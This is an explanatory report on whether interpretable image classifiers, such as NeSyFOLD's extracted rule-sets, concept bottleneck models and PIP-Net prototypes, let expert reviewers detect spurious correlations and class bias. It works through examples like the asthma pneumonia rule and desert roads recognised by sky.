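# Whether interpretable image classifiers can expose spurious correlations and class biases to expert reviewers

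## What the claim is and what it rests on

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into fixed classes, such as "wolf" and "husky", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its makers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of test pictures it puts in the right class. A classifier can be accurate for a bad reason. If most of the wolves in the collected pictures stand on snow, a program that only detects snow will label most of them correctly, but it will also label a husky on snow as a wolf.

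One proposal for catching such faults is to write out the classifier's way of deciding as a short list of if-then rules. A domain expert, such as a radiologist for chest X-rays, can then read the list and notice what the accuracy score hides, without knowing any machine learning. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), who presented *NeSyFOLD*, a method for extracting such rules from a trained network, wrote that experts can readily scrutinise them for "potential biases towards specific classes or learning of non-intuitive class representations". *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) makes a similar case for data in tables and recommends that domain experts audit every rule, whether or not it looks discriminatory.

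The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of a rule the expert would read, which classifies a picture as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. Each of these three true-or-false conditions is called a predicate. A rule-set is an ordered list of such rules, which the program tries in turn until one fits. Its size is the total number of predicates across all the rules, so the bedroom rule adds three. Researchers use size as a rough measure of readability because people find a rule-set harder to follow as the number of predicates grows.

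### How training works and why the test score stays high

Most of the classifiers at issue are convolutional neural networks. The computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and the network turns that grid into one score per class through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, which are called weights. Engineers feed in pictures with known labels, compare the network's output with the right answer, shift the weights a little to shrink the error, and repeat until the error stops falling. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) described the same loop for a network of about 600 weights trained on patient records. Image networks have millions of weights but are trained the same way. Using anything in the picture that helps to predict the label will reduce the error,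 and no step in the training separates the object being classified, such as an animal, from its background.

The most important parts of the network here are its filters, which some papers call kernels. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture or the output of an earlier layer. It produces large numbers wherever the patch underneath matches its pattern, which may be an edge or a colour in the first layers and can be something more like an object in the last. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, found that filters in the last convolutional layer respond strongly to sets of similar images, which split a class into distinct sub-classes.

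A concept is a visual property that a person can name, such as "bed" or "sand". Readable rules for images depend on the network's filters corresponding, at least roughly, to concepts. The filters have only index numbers, so a person or a second program must attach a name, called a semantic label, before "filter 54 is active" can be read as "bathtub".

In a hypothetical training set of 100 wolf pictures and 100 husky pictures, 95 of the wolves and 5 of the huskies stand on snow. A network trained on these pictures might detect only snow and answer "wolf" whenever it finds some.

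| Pictures | Number | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 95 | wolf | 95 |
| Wolf elsewhere | 5 | husky | 0 |
| Husky on snow | 5 | wolf | 0 |
| Husky elsewhere | 95 | husky | 95 |

The snow detector gets 190 of 200 pictures right, or 95%. A network can memorise its training pictures, so engineers hold some back as a test set, usually chosen at random from the same collection. This guards against memorising but doesn't reveal whether the network relies on snow, since about 95% of the test wolves and 5% of the test huskies will also be standing on it.

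In general, with equal numbers of the two animals, if a share *p* of the wolves and a share *q* of the huskies stand on snow, the detector's accuracy is

$$\frac{p + (1 - q)}{2}.$$

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.05, accuracy is 0.95. If snow is equally common behind both animals, *p* equals *q* and accuracy falls to one half, which is chance level. Accuracy is zero on huskies in snow.

The test can even lead engineers to choose the wrong network. A rival that relies on the animal itself, and is right 93% of the time on any ground, would lose the comparison by two points and be discarded. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this as a common trap in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The pictures that engineers use to choose between models often contain the same misleading links as the training pictures, so performance stays high until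 the model is put to use. Networks also tend to use the easiest cue available, such as a background texture or a watermark. Delzer and Bender's examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, and one that based its pneumonia predictions on markers showing which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Working out accuracy separately for the four rows of the table would expose the problem, because two of the rows would score zero. But a reviewer would have to suspect snow already to sort the pictures that way, and a large collection offers thousands of other features to sort by. Advocates of readable classifiers want reviewers to get that suspicion from reading the rules. A reviewer can read "Wolf if snow, otherwise husky" in a second and then know which pictures to collect.

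### What the expert is looking for

The link between snow and wolves is a spurious correlation because it holds in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to what makes an animal a wolf. When a trained model relies on such a link to make predictions, the link is a shortcut. A model can ignore a spurious correlation in the data, so finding one in the pictures does not show that the model uses it.

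Class bias is a systematic tendency to favour, neglect or misdescribe particular classes. For example, if a collection holds 900 images of bedrooms and 100 of hotel rooms, a model that labels every image "bedroom" is 90% accurate but mislabels every hotel room. In a rule-set, this fault would appear as the absence of any rule leading to "hotel room".

A non-intuitive class representation is a way of recognising a class that a person who knows the subject would not expect. For example, a model might identify "desert road" by the sky, without using sand or a road as cues. Such a representation is less clearly a fault. Desert roads tend to have a lot of open sky above them, so the cue may work quite well on new pictures. The expert's surprise is a reason to investigate, but it may not indicate a fault.

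### The asthma rule

The argument for reading a model before using it is older than modern image networks, and its standard example uses patient records. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying, so that hospitals could safely treat them at home. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, including a rule learner, on the records of 14,199 patients, using 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give samples of the rule learner's output, such as a rule that puts any patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 at high risk. A doctor can check a rule like that against existing medical knowledge.

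*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes another rule that failed the check. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Without hospital care, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, though, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) added in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would mean sending home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

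The rule would have looked as good on the 4,352 test patients as on the training patients, because both groups came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. Ambrosino and colleagues had warned that the records covered only hospital patients, and that any model built from them assumed that patients with a low death rate in hospital would do no worse at home. That assumption was false for patients with asthma.

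Finding the asthma pattern also changed which models the researchers were willing to use. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged the networks too risky, reasoning that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to repair that error, but worried more about similar ones that nobody could see. So they chose logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per finding. It had also picked up the asthma pattern, but a person could correct it by changing a single weight.

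Caruana co-wrote the 1990s comparison, so this is a first-hand account, though published about two decades later. It is good evidence that one line of a readable model can expose a fault that testing missed, but weaker evidence for the rest of the claim, partly because the rule sets in that project were long. Those that Cooper and colleagues report contained 90 to 427 rules, with an average of 204. If the asthma rule was in a set of that size, someone picked it out from many others.

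The rules were also incomplete. When Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the pneumonia data with a different readable model, which draws a separate risk curve for each finding, they saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, Caruana explained in the summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The neural network had probably learned those patterns anyway, so a person reading the rules to learn about the network would have found the asthma problem but missed the others.

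The claim also rests on extending rules from tables to images. "Has asthma" was a column in the hospital database, so the meaning of the predicate was already known. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* keeps this advantage because its rules refer directly to the columns of the table. An image has only pixels, so every name in a rule about images depends on somebody having labelled a filter correctly.

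### Kinds of explanation

A rule-set is a global explanation, which describes how a model decides over all images. A local explanation covers the decision on one image. The most familiar kind is the heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the prediction. A heat map might highlight the snow in one wolf picture, but the viewer has to check many more to learn whether the network does this with wolves in general. For this reason, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in their paper on the chest X-ray classifier *Attri-Net*, consider global explanations particularly helpful for detecting unwanted behaviour. Global explanations are less detailed, since the word "snow" in a rule does not show where in the picture the snow was, or whether it was really a white wall. The distinction between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp. Delzer and Bender describe a technique that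 sorts large numbers of heat maps into clusters, which combines local explanations into something close to a global one.

The other distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. A model is interpretable by design if a person can read the procedure it uses to make decisions. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. Post hoc methods work on networks that already exist, but nothing guarantees that their explanations are true. Sun and colleagues point to experiments in which some heat maps stayed consistent even after researchers had replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heat map that stays consistent cannot reveal much about that learning.

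Rule-sets can fall on either side of this line. If the network still makes the decisions and the rules only describe it, they are a post hoc explanation, and the reader needs to know their fidelity, which is the share of images on which the rule-set gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy. The rule "wolf if snow, otherwise husky" has perfect fidelity to the snow detector but is wrong on 5% of the pictures. Someone looking for faults needs those errors, because the rule should fail wherever the network fails. In practice the match is looser. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, drew rules from a network that sorted newsgroup messages into four topics. The rules matched the network's answers with an F-score of 0.80, where 1 is full agreement.

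If the rules make the final decision, as in the system of Padalkar and colleagues, the expert reads the model's actual last step, but only that step is interpretable by design. The predicates in the rules are still filters from an ordinary network, and their names are a post hoc explanation, just as a heat map is.

### Three views and four questions

Supporters of interpretable classifiers hold that experts will find spurious correlations and class biases by reading a short global description of how the model classifies images. Others hold that auditors can find these faults in an opaque network using heat maps and related tools, without replacing it with an interpretable one. A third group holds that testing the model on images from other sources, or on images chosen to break a suspected correlation, reveals more of these faults than any explanation does.

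They disagree on four questions. The first is whether the rules, and the names given to the filters, describe what the network does. The second is whether an expert who reads them will notice a fault that nobody has pointed out. The third is what makes a rule that surprises the expert a bias rather than an unfamiliar way of telling the classes apart. The fourth is whether finding a bias leads to a better classifier.

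## Rules taken from a network and what a reader can find in them

Padalkar and colleagues built NeSyFOLD to find out whether a network relies on meaningful patterns or on "mere coincidental correlations within the dataset". It replaces the last layers of the network with a rule-set that makes the decision. A rule-set that tells three kinds of road apart can be as short as six lines. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023) adds that experts who find a bias or a spurious correlation in the rules can say which pictures the engineers should collect before they retrain the network.

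Whether a reader can find such faults depends on what the rules are made of. NeSyFOLD builds its rules in stages, and each stage discards some information.

### From pictures to ones and zeros

The method starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. Padalkar and colleagues used VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and trained it mainly on scenes from Places, a large public collection of photographs of rooms, roads and other settings. Each scene class had 4,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures.

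They then run all the training pictures through the network again and record what each filter in the last convolutional layer produces. For one picture, that is a small grid of numbers called a feature map. NeSyFOLD reduces the grid to a single number, its norm, by squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If $A_{i,k}$ is the feature map of filter $k$ on picture $i$, the norm is

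$$a_{i,k} = \lVert A_{i,k} \rVert_2.$$

A two-by-two map with the entries 3, 4, 0 and 0 has a norm of 5, and so does a map with 2.5 in all four places. A strong response in one part of the picture can therefore have the same norm as a weak response everywhere, and the norm does not show where the response was.

The next step turns each norm into a yes or a no. Every filter gets its own threshold, which combines the mean of its norms over the *n* training pictures, written $\overline{a_k}$, with their standard deviation:

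$$\theta_k = \alpha\,\overline{a_k} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{i,k}-\overline{a_k}\right)^2}, \qquad \alpha = 0.6,\ \gamma = 0.7.$$

The filter counts as active on a picture if its norm there is above the threshold. The following example uses invented numbers to show this for filter 54 on eight training pictures.

| Picture | Norm | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, large bathtub | 9 | 1 |
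| Bathroom, bathtub | 7 | 1 |
| Bathroom, bathtub half hidden | 5 | 1 |
| Kitchen, big white sink | 5 | 1 |
| Bathroom, shower only | 4 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 4 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 4 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 2 | 0 |

The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The filter seems to respond to bathtubs, but the kitchen sink also gets a 1, and after this step nothing distinguishes it from the large bathtub. The threshold is lower than the mean, as it is with these settings whenever the standard deviation is less than four sevenths of the mean. A filter that responds at a similar level to almost every picture will therefore count as active on many of them.

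Doing this for every filter gives a table of ones and zeros, with one row per training picture and one column per filter. For a task with three classes, the table has 12,000 rows.

### How FOLD-SE-M learns the rules

The program FOLD-SE-M learns default rules from the table. A default rule states what normally holds and lists exceptions. For example, something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin. FOLD-SE-M gives exceptions names such as "ab1", where "ab" is short for "abnormal", and defines each one in a separate rule.

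To write a rule for a class, the program adds conditions that cover many pictures of that class and exclude the others. If the rule still covers pictures of other classes, the program swaps the two groups and looks for conditions that describe the wrongly covered pictures, to use as an exception. In the invented example, "bathroom if filter 54 is active" covers three bathrooms and one kitchen. FOLD-SE-M might then find that filter 12, which responds to cookers, is active on the kitchen and on none of the bathrooms, and write "bathroom if filter 54 is active, unless filter 12 is". An exception can have exceptions too. *FOLD-RM* (2022), which describes a related algorithm, explains that nested exceptions let one rule cover more examples, so the program needs fewer rules.

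The user controls two settings, the ratio and the tail. The ratio limits how many pictures the main part of a rule may match wrongly for each one it matches correctly, before the exceptions remove some of the wrong matches. Padalkar and colleagues mostly set it to 0.8. The tail is the smallest share of the training pictures that a rule may cover. They usually set it to 0.5%, which is 60 pictures in a table of 12,000. A shortcut that decides only a few dozen pictures will therefore not get its own rule for the expert to read.

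The finished rule-set replaces everything after the last convolutional layer. For a new picture, the system computes the norms, applies the stored thresholds and tries the rules in order until one fits. A separate program, s(CASP), can print the reasons for a decision, for example that a picture is a forest road because a tree filter was active and there was no evidence of a house. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (2025) extends this kind of rule extraction to vision transformers, a newer family of image networks.

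### How the filters get their names

At this stage a rule still reads "class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and exception 1 does not apply". In ERIC, the earlier system by Townsend and colleagues, a person named a filter by looking at the pictures that activated it most strongly. NeSyFOLD automates the naming with ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the object each pixel belongs to.

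For each filter in the rules, the program takes the ten ADE20K pictures with the highest norms. It enlarges the filter's feature map to the size of the picture and uses it as a stencil, so that only the regions the filter responded to remain visible. Then it works out what each concept *c* contributes to the visible part:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{\text{visible pixels that belong to } c}{\text{all visible pixels}}.$$

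The labelling method adds up the scores over the ten pictures, rescales them and ranks the concepts. It then names the filter after the top concept and any others that score within a chosen margin of it. In an example from Padalkar and colleagues, a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, its semantic label is "cabinets1_door1". The numbers in the label distinguish filters that share a concept.

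Suppose a hypothetical filter 54 scores 0.55 for bathtub, 0.30 for wall and 0.15 for floor. With a margin of 0.05, its label is "bathtub1". A picture of a white sink can exceed the filter's threshold without affecting this label, because the label comes only from the ten pictures with the highest norms. The rule treats every picture above the threshold alike, so "bathtub" in a rule means "the filter whose strongest responses are mostly to bathtubs is above its threshold".

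The labels are also limited to the words annotators used for the images. Some extracted rules identify bathrooms by "wall". Padalkar and Gupta think the filters probably detect a pattern such as tiles, which ADE20K labels as wall. A reader who took the label literally might report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

There is some evidence that the named filters work as detectors. In a workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then used predicates from the extracted rules to write a new rule by hand, "beach if sand and water". It correctly classified 690 of 1,000 beach pictures, although the network had never been trained on beaches. They tested the rule only on beach pictures, so we don't know how many lakes it would have misclassified as beaches.

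### Getting the rules short enough to read

ERIC is a similar method, and NeSyFOLD's learning and inference steps are based on it. ERIC uses a simpler norm, the sum of the absolute values, and takes the plain mean as the threshold. The larger difference is that ERIC learns rules by growing a decision tree. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule, so conditions near the root recur in many rules. ERIC can also extract rules from several layers of the network, whereas NeSyFOLD uses only the last convolutional layer.

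ERIC's rule-set for telling desert roads, forest roads and streets apart contains 127 predicates, and NeSyFOLD's contains 26 on average. Padalkar and Gupta shorten the rules further by grouping filters that respond to the same parts of the same pictures and treating each group as one predicate. This reduces the number of predicates from 26 to 18 for the road scenes and from 28 to 11 for bathrooms and bedrooms.

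Padalkar and colleagues get the shortest road rules by retraining the network for another 50 rounds with Elite BackProp, a training method that ties each class to a handful of strongly responding filters. This reduces the size of the rule set for road scenes to 7. But the rules then describe the retrained network, so someone auditing a classifier already in use would be reading about a different one, which may have lost some of the original's shortcuts or picked up new ones.

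### A class narrower than its name

The example that Padalkar and colleagues use to explain their notation is a rule for bathrooms:

`target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

Under this rule, picture X shows a bathroom if the bed filter is inactive, the bathtub filter is active and exception 1 does not apply. The rule illustrates the syntax and did not come from a trained network, but it is a good one to practise on.

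The rule requires a bathtub, so a picture of a bathroom with only a shower fails it and passes to the rules below. A later rule may still recognise the bathroom by a toilet and a sink, but if the next rule that fits belongs to "bedroom", the picture gets the wrong class. A reader who knows that some bathrooms have no bathtub can therefore suspect that the model misclassifies them, and can check by following such a picture down the list.

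The bathtub matters less in a rule-set that Padalkar and colleagues did extract, for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. The first bathroom rule tests for a combination of countertop, toilet and sink, and a bathtub appears only in a later rule. Most bathrooms with just a shower should therefore still be classified correctly. However, a close-up of a shower cubicle might not activate any of the filters in the list, and then no rule would apply.

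### Desert roads recognised by the sky

The preprint of the NeSyFOLD paper has an appendix of labelled rule-sets, and one of them gives the clearest case of a non-intuitive class representation. Padalkar and colleagues extracted it from a network retrained with Elite BackProp on desert roads, forest roads and streets. In plain English, the whole rule-set is:

| Order | Class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
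| 1 | Street | "building1" is active |
| 2 | Forest road | "trees1" is active |
| 3 | Desert road | "sky2" is active |
| 4 | Forest road | "tree1" is active |
| 5 | Desert road | "sky1" is active and "building2" is not |
| 6 | Street | "building2" is active |

Most people would expect the rules to identify streets by buildings and forest roads by trees. The rule for desert roads depends on the sky, and no predicate in the list refers to sand, ground or a road. A picture reaches this third rule only if it has failed the first two, so "desert road" here means roughly "open sky, with no sign of buildings or trees".

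A reader can use these rules to predict where the model is likely to go wrong. It may classify a desert road that passes a petrol station as a street, or a forest road across cleared land as a desert road. A road at the bottom of a desert canyon, with little sky in view, may fit no rule. These mistakes would all be uncommon in a test set drawn from the same collection.

Rules from a network without the extra retraining also use the sky. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) found it in a rule for telling desert roads from streets, and treated it as an undesired concept to train out of the network. But the cue can change with the other classes. In the workshop paper, where the alternatives were driveways and forest roads, the main rule for desert roads uses the absence of trees, with an exception for some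 pictures with houses. The network only has to separate the classes it was given, so a reader needs to know the alternatives before deciding that a rule is odd.

Other surprising rules in the appendix probably reflect the labelling more than the network. Before retraining with Elite BackProp, the network for the same three kinds of road produced a rule-set in which 15 of the 18 predicates are named "building". The rules identify one group of forest roads by "building9" and one group of desert roads by "building5". The network may use some building-like texture to classify these roads, but more likely the labelling procedure failed to distinguish the 15 filters, and the rules would look the same in either case.

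A rule-set for five kinds of room is also puzzling because it identifies dining rooms by cabinets and kitchens by chairs, as if someone had swapped the two class names when printing the rules. Padalkar and colleagues don't discuss this, beyond a general remark that rule-sets make less intuitive sense as the number of classes grows. A domain expert would notice the problem immediately but would have to check the pictures to tell whether the names were swapped or the network was badly trained.

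### What rule order reveals

Class bias is harder to see than a strange cue because it usually involves several rules at once. A reader can start at the top of the list, since FOLD-SE-M puts the rules that cover the most training pictures first and leaves outliers to the rules at the bottom. Padalkar and colleagues write of the topmost rules, "Biases may be apparent in these rules, making them ideal for bias detection". They expect a heavy bias in the data, if the network has learned it, to appear as the default in a rule that decides a large share of the pictures.

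The argument for concentrating on the top rules is good for shortcuts that drive most of a model's decisions, but weaker for faults that affect a small group. If a network had learned to detect snow, the first rule extracted from it would be "wolf if snow". But if a hospital tag decides 1% of the X-rays, its rule will be near the bottom of the list, where a reader told to concentrate on the top is least likely to look. If the tag decided only 0.4%, its rule would fall below the usual minimum coverage and not appear.

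Order also changes what the lower rules mean, because each one applies only to pictures that matched no rule above it. In the workshop paper's second rule-set, one rule labels a picture a driveway if "house5_building2" and "road2" are both inactive, and the rule directly below it labels a picture a forest road if "road2" is inactive. Padalkar and colleagues explain the forest road rule as a way of catching unusual forest roads, but as printed it can never apply. An earlier rule has already taken every picture in which "house5_building2" is active, so the driveway rule takes every remaining picture without "road2", and the unusual forest roads would be labelled driveways. An expert should find this kind of class bias, but the system's own developers missed it in a rule-set of only eight rules.

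### Exceptions and negation

An exception shows which pictures a rule would otherwise misclassify, and so which classes the model tends to confuse. One of the rule-sets for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens begins with "kitchen if 'cabinet2' is active, unless exception 1 applies". Exception 1 applies if "bed1" is active and "cabinet1" is not. Evidently the "cabinet2" filter also responded to bedrooms, perhaps to their wardrobes, and the exception keeps those pictures from being classified as kitchens.

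The exception does not apply if a bedroom activates both cabinet filters, so the model still classifies the room as a kitchen even though the bed filter is active. A reader who sees this knows to test bedrooms with a lot of fitted furniture. A quick paraphrase of the rule would lose this detail. The workshop paper, for example, paraphrases a similar kitchen rule as requiring cabinets, no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink, but in the actual rule, a bed rules out a kitchen only if another cabinet filter is inactive.

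Nested exceptions make this kind of tracing slow. For the five kinds of room, the rule-set from the ordinary network has 9 rules that assign a class and 50 that define exceptions, many of them exceptions to other exceptions. *FOLD-RM* notes that such a program would need many more rules if it were written without nesting. The count of predicates therefore understates how hard a heavily nested rule-set is to read.

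Negation shows which class the model falls back on when it finds little evidence. The original FOLD algorithm, described in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), could already find patterns in what is absent, and *FOLD-R++* (2021) allowed negated conditions in the main part of a rule as well as in its exceptions. A class can then be defined entirely by what the filters did not detect. For bathrooms and bedrooms, one extracted rule-set starts with:

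`bedroom :- not sink1_wall1_toilet1, not ab1, not ab2.`

Both exceptions require a particular "wall" filter to be active. If a picture activates no filter in the rule-set, neither exception applies and the model answers "bedroom" without having detected a bed. A photograph of an empty field could well get this answer, and, more importantly, so could a bathroom that is too dark or unusual to activate the sink and toilet filter. Errors on unclear pictures will therefore tend towards "bedroom", which the reader can see from the word "not" in the first rule.

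In these rules, "not" means only that a filter's norm was at or below its threshold. A picture can plainly show a sink and still satisfy "not sink" if the filter responds weakly to that kind of sink.

### How many rules each class has

A class with no rule, like the hotel rooms in the earlier example, is the plainest sign of class bias. Differences in the number of rules are harder to interpret. The road rule-set in the table above has two rules for each class, which looks even-handed. The rule-set for five kinds of room from the retrained network has two rules each for living rooms and kitchens and one each for dining rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The single bedroom rule requires only a bed. One rule may be enough for a class whose members look alike, but for a varied class it could mean that the model recognises only the most common type. The reader would need to know how many pictures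 of the class each rule gets right, which the printed rule-sets don't include.

Rules that can never apply also inflate the count. Besides the forest road rule, the appendix has a list for bathrooms and bedrooms in which one rule assigns every picture without "bed3" to "bathroom", so the next rule, which assigns the same pictures to "bedroom", has no effect.

The experiments could not have shown much class bias of the most familiar kind, which comes from having too few pictures of a class, because every Places class had the same number of training pictures. The network had learned the largest Places task, with ten classes, poorly, so Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules for that task only from the 10% of pictures in each class that the network had classified with the highest confidence. Those pictures are likely to be typical examples, so a class's unusual members, which a biased model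 would neglect, had little chance of influencing the rules.

### Who has read the rules

In all this work, only the people who built the system read the rules. Padalkar and colleagues had no domain expert review a rule-set, and their experiments measure the accuracy, fidelity and size of the rules and how well the labels fit, not whether a reader finds a fault. They mention breast cancer prediction as a future application, where a doctor would read the rules and the filters would need names that ADE20K does not contain. They also write that once experts have suggested changes to the training data, "it is highly likely the retrained model will have less bias", but they did not test this by changing the data and retraining a network.

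## Other readable classifiers and the biases found with them

Extracting rules from a trained network is one of several ways to get a classifier that an expert can read. Other researchers have built networks whose last step combines named concepts, typical image parts or a few features. Some of these networks have exposed faults in real image datasets, including a few faults that nobody had introduced deliberately.

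### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that post hoc explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong" somewhere. If a simple explanation gave the same answer as the model on every possible input, it could replace the model. So an explanation that people use alongside the model must differ from it on some inputs, and they usually can't tell which ones. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten.

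Even close agreement is not enough, because an explanation can give the same answers as a model while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. The same could happen with an image classifier that labels an animal a wolf when it detects snow. If most of the snowy photographs also had a grey sky, the rule "wolf if grey sky" would match the classifier on nearly all of them. An engineer who believed that rule would collect photographs of wolves under blue skies but would not remove the snow that the classifier was using.

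A readable model avoids both problems because it is its own explanation. Rudin also disputes the common belief that such a model must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped much more, because it let the team correct problems in the data and drop false assumptions about how the data was generated. Rudin claims only that bias can be much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model.

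Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data, where the columns already have meanings, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects more generally that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model, and that even models considered interpretable need explaining. Rudin's argument also applies only to the readable last step of image classifiers like NeSyFOLD.

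### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts which concepts from a fixed list are present in a picture, then works out the class from those predictions alone. The concepts have names from the start because people labelled the training pictures with them. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, comes with 312 such concepts, which *LogicCBMs* (2026) describes as bird attributes like beak shape and wing colour. A reader of the second step sees names like "long wings" or "red belly" instead of labels like "filter 54", which appear in NeSyFOLD's raw rules.

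These labels are expensive, and many collections lack them. The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a standard concept bottleneck model classified 65% of CUB test pictures correctly, compared with 88% for an opaque network, although the two were almost equally accurate on a collection of animal photographs. Another known weakness is concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the picture beyond the concept it names.

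Ghosh and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy by starting from a trained opaque network. They learned to predict concepts from its internal features, then trained a small interpretable model together with a selector, which sends each picture either to the small model or to what remains of the network. They repeated this on the remaining pictures until the small models covered at least 90% of the pictures. Each small model's decisions take the form of logic rules over the concepts.

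The test for shortcuts used Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. The opaque network recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. For one waterbird on land that the network misclassified as a landbird, the extracted rule included the concept "forest", so a reader could see that the background was affecting the answer.

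The benchmark's makers planted this fault deliberately, Ghosh and colleagues knew about it, and no ornithologist or other outside reader looked at the rules. The experiment therefore shows that a rule can display a known shortcut, which is a weaker result than a reader finding an unknown one. The gap between 96% and 67% would also have revealed the problem without any rules, but only to someone with background labels.

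The word "forest" could appear in a rule only because it was on the list of concepts. The 312 attributes in CUB describe birds, so a bottleneck model limited to them has no concept for a forest, even if its beak and wing scores partly respond to one. Whoever writes the list has to think of backgrounds in advance. NeSyFOLD has a milder form of this problem because its labels also cover backgrounds such as the sky.

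### Prototype models

Prototype models compare parts of a picture with typical parts learned in training, called prototypes, instead of using a list of names. The reader sees each prototype as a row of small image patches. In ProtoPNet, an early design, a prototype is a list of numbers that the program compares with every location in the network's feature map to find the closest match. According to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

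PIP-Net, a later design, treats each channel of the network's last convolutional layer as a possible prototype. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains, the prototypes compete at every location, and the model keeps only the strongest match for each one anywhere in the picture. If $s_k$ is that match for prototype *k*, the score for class *c* is

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, s_k, \qquad w_{c,k} \ge 0.$$

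No weight is negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class but not subtract it. Training pushes most weights to zero, which leaves something like a scoring sheet. If a picture matches no relevant prototype, every score is zero and the model gives no answer. *PIP-Net* (2023) claims that the set of prototypes "shows the entire reasoning of the model", though the reader still has to work out what the patches in each row have in common.

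Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, applied PIP-Net to four medical image collections: photographs of skin lesions, X-rays of various bones, and hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. The finished models used between 29 prototypes (for ankles) and 119 (for skin), few enough for a person to look through them all.

Nauta and colleagues chose the skin collection because it contains a well-known spurious correlation. Half of the photographs of benign lesions show coloured patches for calibrating colour, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. They compared the locations of the prototypes with existing outlines of the patches and found that 43 prototypes were related to the patches. To check that the model relied on these prototypes, they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. The share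 of these photographs that the model correctly classified as malignant fell from 67% to 9%.

This is strong evidence of a shortcut, which the model's overall accuracy of 94% did not reveal. But other researchers had already reported the patches, and a program used the outlines to find the matching prototypes. Nauta and colleagues say, but did not test, that a person could have picked out these prototypes by eye from 119. This is plausible, since a bright disc beside a lesion is hard to miss.

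When Nauta and colleagues looked through the prototypes for the hip X-rays, they saw that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one view. The hospital takes this view only in the emergency room, for patients who can't move, and such patients very often have a broken hip. The edge of the bed is visible in some of the pictures. With these prototypes switched off, the model found no evidence of a fracture in about half of the pictures from that view, so it had been classifying those by the view alone.

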